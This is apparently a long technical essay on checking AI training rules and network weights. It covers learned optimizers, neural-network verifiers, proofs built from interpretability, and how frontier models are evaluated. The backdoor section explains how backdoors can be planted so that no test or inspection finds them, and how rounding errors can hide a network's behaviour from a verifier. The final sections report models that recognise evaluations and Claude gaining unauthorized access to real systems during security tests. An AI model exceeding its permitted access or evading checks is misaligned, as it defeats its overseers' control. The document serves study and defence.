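No theorem shows that Lion trains better models than AdamW, so the case for it depends on experiments. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, one model reached 77.4 percent accuracy with Lion and 75.5 percent with AdamW. The gain shrank to 0.65 points when the researchers randomly altered the training images, a common practice. On an older type of network, it was 0.1 points. Lion also works best with large batches. In one comparison, the best batch size was 4,096 images for Lion and 256 for AdamW.

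Chen and colleagues report mixed results for language models. On two smaller datasets, Lion reached the same quality as AdamW up to twice as fast. On a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, however, they saw no difference between Lion and Adafactor, another standard optimizer, in how well the models predicted text. They also tested PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers from a 2017 search, and both did worse than AdamW.

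Comparisons of optimizers are easy to get wrong. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists claimed speedups over AdamW of 1.4 times for SOAP, a hand-designed optimizer, and 2 times for Muon. These speedups depend on how carefully researchers tuned AdamW and whether they counted steps or hours. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), SOAP and Muon reached a loss 18 percent lower than AdamW's in the same number of steps. But each pass through the data took 1.72 times as long with SOAP as with AdamW, and 1.45 times as long with Muon. Much of their advantage therefore disappeared when the researchers compared the optimizers by running time.

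Large-scale evidence now favours these hand-designed optimizers over AdamW. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with billions of weights on trillions of tokens at NVIDIA, and SOAP and Muon consistently did better than AdamW. The team first had to modify SOAP because it became unstable with large batches.

Searches have continued since Lion. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) encodes each optimizer as a weighted mixture of basic operations and evolves the mixture on several tasks at once. It reports improvements over Adam on image benchmarks, which is much weaker evidence than NVIDIA's. In *OPTScientist* (2026), several AI agents write optimizers in a restricted language that fixes the type of every stored quantity and the meaning of every operation, because searches over ordinary code tend to produce invalid, fragile programs that are hard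 to audit. The restricted language makes it easier to check that the code follows the stated rule, but it doesn't show that the rule will work on a larger model. For that reason, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey, recommends testing discovered optimizers especially carefully across model sizes.

### Training rules held in networks

A training rule can be a neural network instead of a readable program. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to be the optimizer. One part of VeLO takes information about each block of weights in the network being trained and generates the settings for a much smaller network, which then computes the update for each weight. Training VeLO took 4,000 chip-months, compared with 3,000 chip-days for the search that found Lion, though on different chips.

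Metz's team reported that VeLO needed no tuning and trained more than 14 percent of their test tasks over 16 times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent re-evaluation, notes that the user must still specify in advance how many steps the training will last, because VeLO uses the fraction remaining to decide its updates. Extending a run or stopping it early therefore makes that input wrong.

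There is no two-line argument like the one for Lion for VeLO's own updates, because their size depends on what its network has learned. But an engineer could add one line that resets any weight beyond a chosen limit to that limit. The weights would then stay in range whatever updates VeLO produced, and proving this wouldn't require analyzing how VeLO works. Proving convergence is much harder, because the added line doesn't make VeLO's updates point in a useful direction.

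DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, is a rule for reinforcement learning, also held in a network. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, summarize the work, which they published in *Nature*. The usual algorithms define by equation what an agent should learn from its rewards. In DiscoRL a network, called the meta-network, does this. It starts with random weights, and the discovery process then repeats these steps:

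1. Many agents play different games, and each learns by following the meta-network's current rule.
2. The system measures how well the agents perform.
3. It works backwards through the agents' learning to find which changes to the meta-network would have led to better performance, and makes a small change in that direction.

After this process, the meta-network's weights stay fixed and the rule can train new agents. Oh's team used 57 Atari games to discover Disco57, then tested it on two other collections of games. They used all three collections, 103 environments in total, to discover Disco103. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including games not used to discover them. They also made the process deterministic, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun it exactly. Rerunning it would confirm where the rule came from, but not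 that it works well elsewhere.

The team released Disco103, so outsiders can test it. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared it with DQN, an older hand-written algorithm, on six games:

| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Higher scores are better, so Disco103 won on two games. On Breakout it barely beat a rule with random weights, which scored 1.4. This was not a replication of the original work. Gaspard used small networks that read the game's memory instead of its images, and trained them for only 4 million steps. Scores also varied widely among the five agents for each game. But the result is useful to someone deciding whether to use Disco103 on a small problem, who could not have predicted it from the meta-network's weights.

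A score can also improve for the wrong reason. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train an agent to navigate alongside a partner that was also learning. The team's score rose by 1.07 points, but when the researchers paired the trained agent with the partner as it was before training, the score was 0.12 points lower than at the start. So the improvement came from the partner, or from habits that worked only with the trained partner. In runs eight times as long, Disco103 overtook the hand-written algorithm that had led in the short runs, so short tests alone could have led to the wrong choice.

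Choosing a form for a new training rule involves a tradeoff between interpretability and scalability. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several ways of discovering such rules. It rates rules encoded as neural networks as the most scalable but almost completely uninterpretable, and rules written by a language model as highly interpretable.

### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

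For Borg, Google chose AlphaEvolve's seven-line rule over a trained network for both its readability and its performance. The rule scores a machine as −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c and m are the shares of its free processor capacity and free memory that the job would take.

A reader can work out more from this formula than that it prefers balanced shares. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it:

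| Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 GB | 0.05 | 0.5 | −10.65 |
| 4 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 8 | 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

The machine with 40 free cores gets the worst score. Placing the job there would leave 38 cores with only 16 GB, and most of them might stay idle because new jobs also need memory. The rule is meant to reduce this waste. The formula also ranks the machine with 8 free cores above the one with 4, so when the proportions are equal it selects the emptier machine. An engineer who expected the rule to pack machines tightly would notice this at once, but with a trained network they would have to discover it by testing.

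The 0.7 percent saving depends on which jobs arrive and in what order, so it can't be determined by reading the formula. At a company with different jobs, the same rule could do worse than the one it replaced. A trained network would need the same measurements. The code does have a practical advantage. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) explains that discovered algorithms need no further calls to a language model once the search is over.

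### What a checked optimizer leaves open about the network

People use a scheduling rule directly, but they use an optimizer to produce another system, the trained network. Lion's bound holds for every possible sequence of gradients, so we can learn almost nothing about the network from it. Training data affect the weights only through the gradients. Suppose one company trains a network to flag malicious software, and another trains the same network with the labels reversed, so that it flags safe programs and lets malicious ones through. The bound holds for both networks at every step, as does any other property that holds for all gradients, so such properties cannot be used to tell the networks apart.

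The bound on the weights does not even limit what a simple classifier can decide. Some classifiers consist of ReLU layers without added constants and pick the category with the highest output. Multiplying every weight in such a network by 0.01 multiplies all the outputs by the same positive number, so the highest output stays the highest. Apart from rounding, the network can therefore make any decision with tiny weights that it could make with large ones.

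Convergence proofs are about the loss on the training examples, which is only a rough guide to what people want from a network. Chen's team found that an image classifier trained with Lion made more errors on the training images than one trained with AdamW, but was 2 points more accurate on new images. Two networks with the same loss can also behave differently. In the benchmark on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, the ScheduleFree optimizer reached a loss similar to that of other optimizers, but the quality of what its models generated differed. Chen's team saw a smaller difference of this kind in language models. Models trained with Lion and Adafactor predicted text equally well, but Lion's scored 0.6 to 1 point higher on writing tasks. The team considers the prediction measure arguably more reliable, so that difference may mean little.

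A short rule offers some protection against a hostile author. Lion applies the same three lines to every weight and has only four adjustable numbers, which leaves hardly any room to hide a preference about what the trained model should say. A learned optimizer has far more room, and nobody could rule out a hidden preference by reading its weights. But even if every line of the optimizer is proved correct, the training examples and rewards can give a network almost any preference, so somebody has to examine the network itself to find out which ones it has acquired.

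## Checking a weight update

In some ways a trained network is easier to verify than an ordinary program. Its mathematical definition has no open-ended loops and none of the memory addresses, parallel threads or undefined behaviour that complicate proofs about machine code and GPU kernels. A chatbot does loop, because it feeds each word it produces back in as input, but the maximum length of its text limits the number of repetitions. Weights are still hard to check because the network's formula is enormous and people seldom have a precise statement to prove about it.

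### Bounding every neuron

Most network verifiers start from a range of allowed inputs and work out a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Take the small network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x from 0 to 2. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. The input to the other neuron, x − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the ranges shows that f(x) is between −1 and 2. These bounds are sound but loose. To reach −1, x would have to be 0 in one neuron and 2 in the other.

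The looseness comes from ReLU(x − 1), which is *undecided*: its input can be positive or negative. A verifier can split the problem into two cases:

- If x is at most 1, ReLU(x − 1) is 0, so f(x) = x, which is between 0 and 1.
- If x is at least 1, both neurons pass their inputs through, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Together the cases give the true range, 0 to 1. In the case where x is at least 1, the verifier has to keep the formulas as well as the ranges, because the ranges alone would again omit the fact that both neurons receive the same x.

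A network with k undecided neurons can need 2ᵏ cases. Thirty such neurons already give a billion, so verifiers try to tighten the bounds before they split anything. The tool α,β-CROWN encloses each undecided neuron between two straight lines. When z runs from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2 and never below the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1. With z = x − 1, this gives

x − x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1)

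The left side is x/2, which is never negative. The right side can reach 2 if α = 0, but it is always 1 if α = 1. With the right slope, the tool finds the exact range without splitting. It looks for good slopes by gradient ascent, which is similar to the method that trains networks. In larger networks the lines rarely fit perfectly, so the tool still splits some neurons and bounds each case separately.

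Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that no such trick is likely to work every time. They proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, which means as hard as 3-SAT and thousands of related problems for which nobody knows an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially. One can see why by turning a 3-SAT formula into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The condition "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" becomes the neuron

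ReLU(y − x − z)

which outputs 1 for the only combination that breaks the condition and 0 for the other seven. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it can rule out half-true values. Asking whether some input makes all these outputs zero is then the same as solving the formula. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't change this, because they are still not polynomial.

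This result is no reason to prefer programs, because comparing two loop-free programs is just as hard in the worst case. One of them could contain the same 3-SAT formula. SMT solvers and network verifiers often succeed anyway.

### What current tools can verify

Katz's team tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. One of the ten properties they checked is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

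The competition's main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. A selection of its results shows what it can handle:

| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Safety rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
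| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its category | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, sometimes for a single pixel | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same, for the smallest possible change in brightness | 123 | 0 | 77 |

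The tool did better on the network with 138 million weights than on the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. If only one pixel can change, few neurons are undecided, however many weights the network has. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, multiply their internal values by one another, and straight lines approximate these products poorly. The benchmark's designers had already reduced the tested transformers to two or three layers and replaced one kind of normalization to make them easier to verify.

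Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result needs a separate check because the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that always returned "proved" would also score about 200. On other benchmarks, ACT received penalties for ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one such penalty, and the winner had one. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty, although its developers had Claude write it over two months. The organizers want tools eventually to supply proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody would have to trust the verifier, whoever wrote it.

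The results also benefit from preparation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that participants choose their tools' settings before the final test problems become public. Many tools need this tuning, so a reviewer with an unfamiliar network might do worse.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such classifier labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers exceed 95 percent on the same collection. For 66 percent of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. A classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled 57 percent of images correctly, with proofs for 35 percent. These proofs cover only small changes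 to the tested images, not new photographs.

### Comparing the old weights with the new

A reviewer of a weight update usually has the old weights too, and can ask how far the new network's outputs can move away from the old ones. *Differential verification* is the counterpart of equivalence checking for this purpose. Given networks f and g, a range of inputs and a tolerance ε, it tries to prove that

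|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the range

Suppose the old network is g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.98 × ReLU(x − 1), and a compression program rounds 0.98 to 1, which turns g into the f of the earlier example. For inputs from 0 to 2, the exact range of g is 0 to 1.02 and that of f is 0 to 1. Those ranges show only that the outputs differ by at most 1.02. Subtracting the formulas first gives a much better answer:

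g(x) − f(x) = 0.02 × ReLU(x − 1)

which is never more than 0.02.

*ReluDiff* (2020) describes a tool that does this for larger networks by pairing each neuron with its counterpart and working through both networks in step. If a weight changes from w to w′ and the value it multiplies changes from v to v′, then

w′v′ − wv = w′(v′ − v) + (w′ − w)v

The term w′(v′ − v) carries forward the differences from earlier layers, and (w′ − w)v adds the effect of changing this weight. ReLU never makes a difference larger. If the two networks are identical, both terms are zero in every layer, which immediately proves that the outputs match. A tool that analyses the networks separately can struggle to prove even this. *NeuroDiff* (2020) gets tighter bounds by keeping formulas as well as ranges for the differences.

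For a classifier, the exact outputs may not matter as long as the updated network picks the same category. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) gives sound checks for both output agreement and category agreement, and also proposes a check that requires agreement only where a network is confident. The competition's new specification format can refer to two networks, so general verifiers can now be applied to these problems too.

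These methods suit compression, such as rounding weights to fewer bits or deleting the least important ones, because the goal is a network whose outputs differ little from the original's. But the bounds can become useless in deep networks. If each of 80 layers could at worst double the difference, an initial difference of one millionth would give a bound of about 10¹⁸, even though most of the errors would cancel in practice. The networks in this research are far smaller than those used in chatbots.

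Bounding how much a network's answers change is less useful after fine-tuning, which is supposed to change them. A small bound would show that the fine-tuning had achieved little, while a large one would allow for both improvement and damage. Differential verification could still check that part of the network's behaviour is unchanged. For example, engineers who retrain a collision-avoidance network for high altitudes could try to prove that its advice stays the same at low altitudes, which they can specify as a range of numbers. For a chatbot, they would have to specify every question unrelated to the new training, and nobody knows how to write that as a range of inputs.

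### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Bounding every neuron makes no use of what the network has learned. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out a network's method from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned explanations of these methods into proofs of model performance. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest number in a short list.

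There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers when each number can take 64 values. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this takes far too long for bigger problems. A shorter proof can use the explanation of how the network works, which is that it attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. This proof requires calculating how much more attention each number receives than each smaller one, then putting an upper limit on how much the rest of the list could disturb the result. These steps involve going through pairs or triples of numbers instead of entire lists.

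Gross's team tried 102 versions of such proofs. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation didn't cover. It looks like noise, and its effects probably cancel most of the time, but unless someone can prove that they do, the bound has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up. Bounds on rounding errors in long sums have the same weakness.

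*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a type of layer that the original transformers lacked. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proofs guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks and ran three times as fast as testing every input. There are only 14,400 inputs, so the saving has no practical value yet. The proofs were more useful as a test of the explanations, because earlier explanations of the same networks gave no meaningful guarantee.

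These proofs leave the weights as they are, which is a step short of translating the network into a program. They also depend on tasks with an exact right answer, such as finding the largest number in a list.

### Matching the proof to the network that runs

Researchers normally train a network in one program, export it to a standard file format and give that file to a verifier. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that each conversion can change what the network computes. For example, two programs may treat the edges of an image differently. A proof would then be valid for the version the verifier checked, but might not hold for the network in use.

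The TorchLean framework defines a network once, in Lean, and uses that definition to run the network, train it and prove things about it. Outside tools can supply bounds for Lean to check. For the small network f, a tool might supply the two straight lines with α = 1, and Lean would only have to confirm that ReLU lies between them.

George and colleagues also proved that their procedure for computing gradients returns the correct derivative for any network built from supported operations, provided that each operation's own derivative is right. So it is possible to verify that a training step calculated the intended gradient. This guards against software bugs but doesn't show whether the update is a good one. TorchLean can also run networks on GPU kernels for speed, but it labels these as unverified, and they would need their own proofs.

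Rounding can also make a network behave differently from what was verified, as it can with GPU kernels, because most network verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact. A network that adds 16,777,216 to its input and later subtracts it should return an input of 1 unchanged, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it returns 0. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used this kind of error to hide a network's behaviour from a verifier (*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, 2021).

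TorchLean can interpret the same network over real numbers or over 32-bit floating-point numbers, so users can specify which a theorem covers. The competition's organizers instead run every claimed counterexample in one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that claimed the counterexample gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. So two tools can give opposite answers to the same problem and both score. A reviewer can avoid most such cases by asking for a safety margin wider than the likely rounding error.

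### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Weights received from another company may contain a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that in some cases neither testing a model nor reading its weights can reveal a backdoor.

Their result about testing relies on *digital signatures*. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. Suppose a bank hires a firm to train a network that approves loans. The firm adds a component that reads the last digits of the amounts in an application as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the decision. Assuming that secure signatures exist, nobody without the key can feasibly find an application on which the altered network and the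 original give different decisions, so the bank could run trillions of tests without detecting the change. It might still notice the signature checker if it examined the weights.

The result about reading the weights covers a narrower group of networks, in which training leaves one layer at its random starting values. The attacker draws those values from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction. Moving an input a little in that direction changes the network's decision. The theorem for a method called random Fourier features assumes that *learning with errors*, the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors added, is hard. Much of the new encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient inspector can tell the altered network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training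 data. Goldwasser's team proved a similar result for a simple ReLU network under a different assumption, and both assumptions are unproven.

These theorems rule out an efficient scanner that can reliably detect whether any given set of weights contains a backdoor. They don't imply that ordinary networks have backdoors, or that no network can be verified. If α,β-CROWN proves that no change of up to 1/255 alters an image's label, then no backdoor triggered by a change that small can alter it either. A buyer can reject every network for which such a proof fails. This policy is sound but incomplete, since it also rejects many networks without backdoors.

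The hidden direction also requires the attacker to choose the random starting values. A buyer who supplied those values and then repeated the training exactly would get untampered weights, but for a large model this would take as much computation as the original training.

Programs can contain signature checks too, and tests would miss them just as surely. But if a program is only meant to be a faster version of an old one, a proof that the two are equivalent rules out any backdoor the old one didn't have, without anyone looking for it. For weights, only a differential proof offers a similar guarantee.

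Sometimes people can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use patterns in the right answers to do so. In a simplified version, the inputs and outputs are whole numbers modulo a prime, and the right answers follow an unknown rule h such that

h(x + r) = h(x) + h(r)

To find the answer for x, the user picks a random r, runs the network on x + r and on r, and subtracts the results. Each input is completely random on its own, so an attacker who chose x cannot make either one a trigger. If the network is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, this method is wrong at most 2 percent of the time, and a majority vote over repeated attempts makes an error very unlikely.

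Goldwasser and Shafer's team proved versions of this for several kinds of rule, including those close to linear functions or polynomials of real numbers. The defence works for any weights, but only when the right answers have a known structure. Advice about a job offer has no such structure, and adding a random number to the question would produce nonsense.

### The missing specification

Every proof so far has established an exact statement, such as "the label stays the same" or "the output is the largest number", but nobody has a formal specification of honesty or harmlessness.

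A chatbot's honesty is better defined as not asserting what it believes to be false than as making only true statements. Requiring every statement to be true would forbid fiction and treat innocent mistakes as lies, and a checker would need a way to decide the truth of any sentence in any language. But checking whether a chatbot asserts what it believes to be false requires a definition of belief that a program could evaluate from the weights. Researchers can find internal patterns that often go with true or false statements, and these are useful evidence but fall far short of a definition.

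Whether a text is harmless depends on circumstances that may not appear in it. The same explanation of how a lock works can help a locksmith or a burglar. A verifier could in principle prove that a model never prints certain words, but the model could still give harmful instructions in other words.

Researchers can instead specify that a classifier's answer should stay the same when a sentence is reworded, as they did in the 2026 competition. Some of the sentences were questions from users who wanted to know whether they were talking to a robot. The researchers generated reworded versions of each sentence, used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. A small network then had to give the same answer everywhere in the box. It failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, even though its developers had trained it to be robust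 in this way.

A proof for one of the other 418 boxes is also weaker than it sounds. A reworded question may fall outside the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. If that model placed a harmless sentence in the wrong box, the small network would be guaranteed to misclassify it.

### What companies do with frontier models

Companies combine behavioural tests, interpretability and monitoring to check their most capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, considers *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", based partly on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, and an assessment of the model's behaviour. It also argues that monitoring and restrictions on what the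 models can reach would probably limit the harm. A reviewer has to weigh each of these judgments of probability separately.

Behavioural tests of a model can mislead, as tests of a GPU kernel can, because the model or kernel may respond to signs that it is being tested. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Interpretability can help expose this problem. The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that when researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognizing a test, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. But failing to find such a pattern doesn't establish that none exists.

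Monitoring covers what models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, because the search that assembled the transcripts had left some out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

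The larger scan is much better evidence, but it depends on which signs it looked for and on Claude's judgment of its own behaviour. It also covers only past situations, and a weight update can change how a model acts in later ones.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that the whole field lacks agreed measurements. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. In program searches, an evaluator can at least run hidden tests against a reference program, whereas there is no reference chatbot with the right values to compare a model against.

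The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's argument in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. But it judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version suggested to METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. They accepted the low-risk conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities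 were still limited, and relied less on the safeguards and the alignment training. A weight update that makes a model more capable undermines their main reason for accepting that conclusion.

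## Whether the advantage comes from the form or from the structure

Learned weights are hard to check partly because of the task they perform. Nobody has a specification of honesty for a chatbot, whether it runs on weights or on code. Another part of the difficulty comes from how the computation is organized. The remaining question is whether weights are also harder to check because they are numbers instead of code.

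### What no checker can decide

Rice's theorem, from 1951, is about properties of a program's behaviour, such as never returning a negative number. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a multiplication.

To see why it is true, suppose a tool could always tell whether a program squares its input. Take any program a and any input i, and write a new program t:

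t(n): run a on i, then return n × n

If a finishes on i, t is a squaring program, and if a runs forever, t never returns anything. The tool's answer about t would therefore show whether a finishes on i, and Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. The same argument works for other properties.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They assume that people have already written a function that correctly accepts or rejects any output for any input. Even then, no verifier can decide for every AI system whether the function would accept all its outputs. Their argument uses a system that contains a copy of the verifier and runs that copy on the system's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the system gives an output the function rejects, and otherwise it gives only outputs the function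 accepts, so either verdict is wrong.

This matters less to a reviewer than it may seem, because a reviewer only has to decide about one program and can reject any program that comes without a proof.

### Loops and memory

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a standard network of fixed size, because the network always stops and its input has a fixed number of bits. If the input has L bits, a checker could decide whether a property holds by trying all 2ᴸ inputs. The collision-avoidance networks in ACAS Xu take five numbers, so at 32 bits each there are 2¹⁶⁰ inputs, or about 10⁴⁸, which is too many to try. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that the verification problem stays NP-complete even when the network computes at a fixed precision.

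Networks lose this protection once they run in a loop with unlimited memory. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a ReLU network with at most four neurons in each layer can simulate any computer program if its output is fed back in as the next input. The network stores the program's memory in the digits of a single number, so that the bits 0, 1, 1 become 0.133 in base 4. This requires exact arithmetic, because a 32-bit floating-point number can hold only about a dozen of these digits.

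Similar results hold for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a checker can decide if there is any text that makes a transformer give a certain answer. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a realistic kind of transformer can carry out any computation if it can write unlimited intermediate text.

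| What is being checked | Can a method always decide? |
|---|---|
| Program without loops, fixed-size data | Yes, but NP-hard |
| Fixed-size feedforward network | Yes, but NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder with fixed-precision arithmetic | Yes, but provably intractable in the worst case |
| Transformer encoder with unlimited text, and precision that grows with it | No |
| Narrow network in a loop, no limit on steps | No |
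| Transformer with unlimited intermediate text | No |
| Program with loops and unlimited memory | No |

In theory, arbitrary programs are harder to check than fixed-size networks, contrary to the common view. But both code and networks include easier and harder cases.

No real machine has unlimited memory, so every real system is, strictly speaking, decidable. This helps little in practice because, as Melo's team points out, one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states. They also note that developers make a language model stop after a fixed number of steps, but often then run it as an agent inside an outer loop that may have no such limit.

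### A network printed as code

Writing a neural network as code does not seem to be enough to make it easy to verify. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) wrote 912 verification problems in C, ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights, and gave them to eight leading tools for verifying ordinary software. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11 percent of the problems and a wrong one on 3 percent. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

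Specialized network verifiers do far better, although on different problems and usually with exact arithmetic. The software tools had a harder task because they had to account for rounding. For example, in exact arithmetic the function x / (|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. So there are good reasons to verify the code that actually runs, but writing these networks as code didn't make them easier to verify.

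*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a programming language designed to match the way transformers compute. The translation is exact if one kind of normalization step can be replaced by a simpler linear one. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a text, the resulting program is 16,201,616 lines long, which is too long for people to review in practice.

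The team then deleted every part that made little difference to the answers, leaving three lines that count how often each character occurs and pick the most common one. The same procedure worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which the transformers still gave right answers for texts longer than those in training, and for nine of 14 formal languages. It failed for every model that couldn't handle longer texts. Because a shortened program only had to match the transformer on at least 90 percent of random inputs to count as a success, proving something about the three lines doesn't prove it about the transformer.

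What helped was the structure that the pruning exposed. Programs with proofs tend to have similar advantages:

- They come in parts with separate specifications. Ten parts with two cases each need 20 checks if each part can be checked alone, but 1,024 if every combination matters.
- They are short, or repeat a short step many times.
- Somebody knows an invariant for each loop.
- The search that produced them stayed within what the checker could handle, as CryptOpt's did.

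For AI in general, Melo's team recommends starting from a few operations with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Neural networks can have such structure too. For example, a final step that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees an output in that range whatever the weights are.

### Turning a learned policy into a decision tree

Instead of translating a network exactly, researchers can train a simpler program to imitate it. The best-known example is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It starts with a network that plays a game or controls a machine, and produces a *decision tree*, a set of nested questions such as "is the ball left of the paddle?" that end in an action. It repeats these steps:

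1. Let the current tree play, and record the situations it gets into.
2. Ask the network what it would do in each.
3. Train a new tree on all the answers so far, giving more weight to situations where a wrong move would be costly.

The weighting in the third step allows a much smaller tree. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967.

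| Task | Nodes | Score of tree | Score of network | Proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far the input can change without changing the move, at five positions |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | It never loses (after a repair) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, with simplified physics |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

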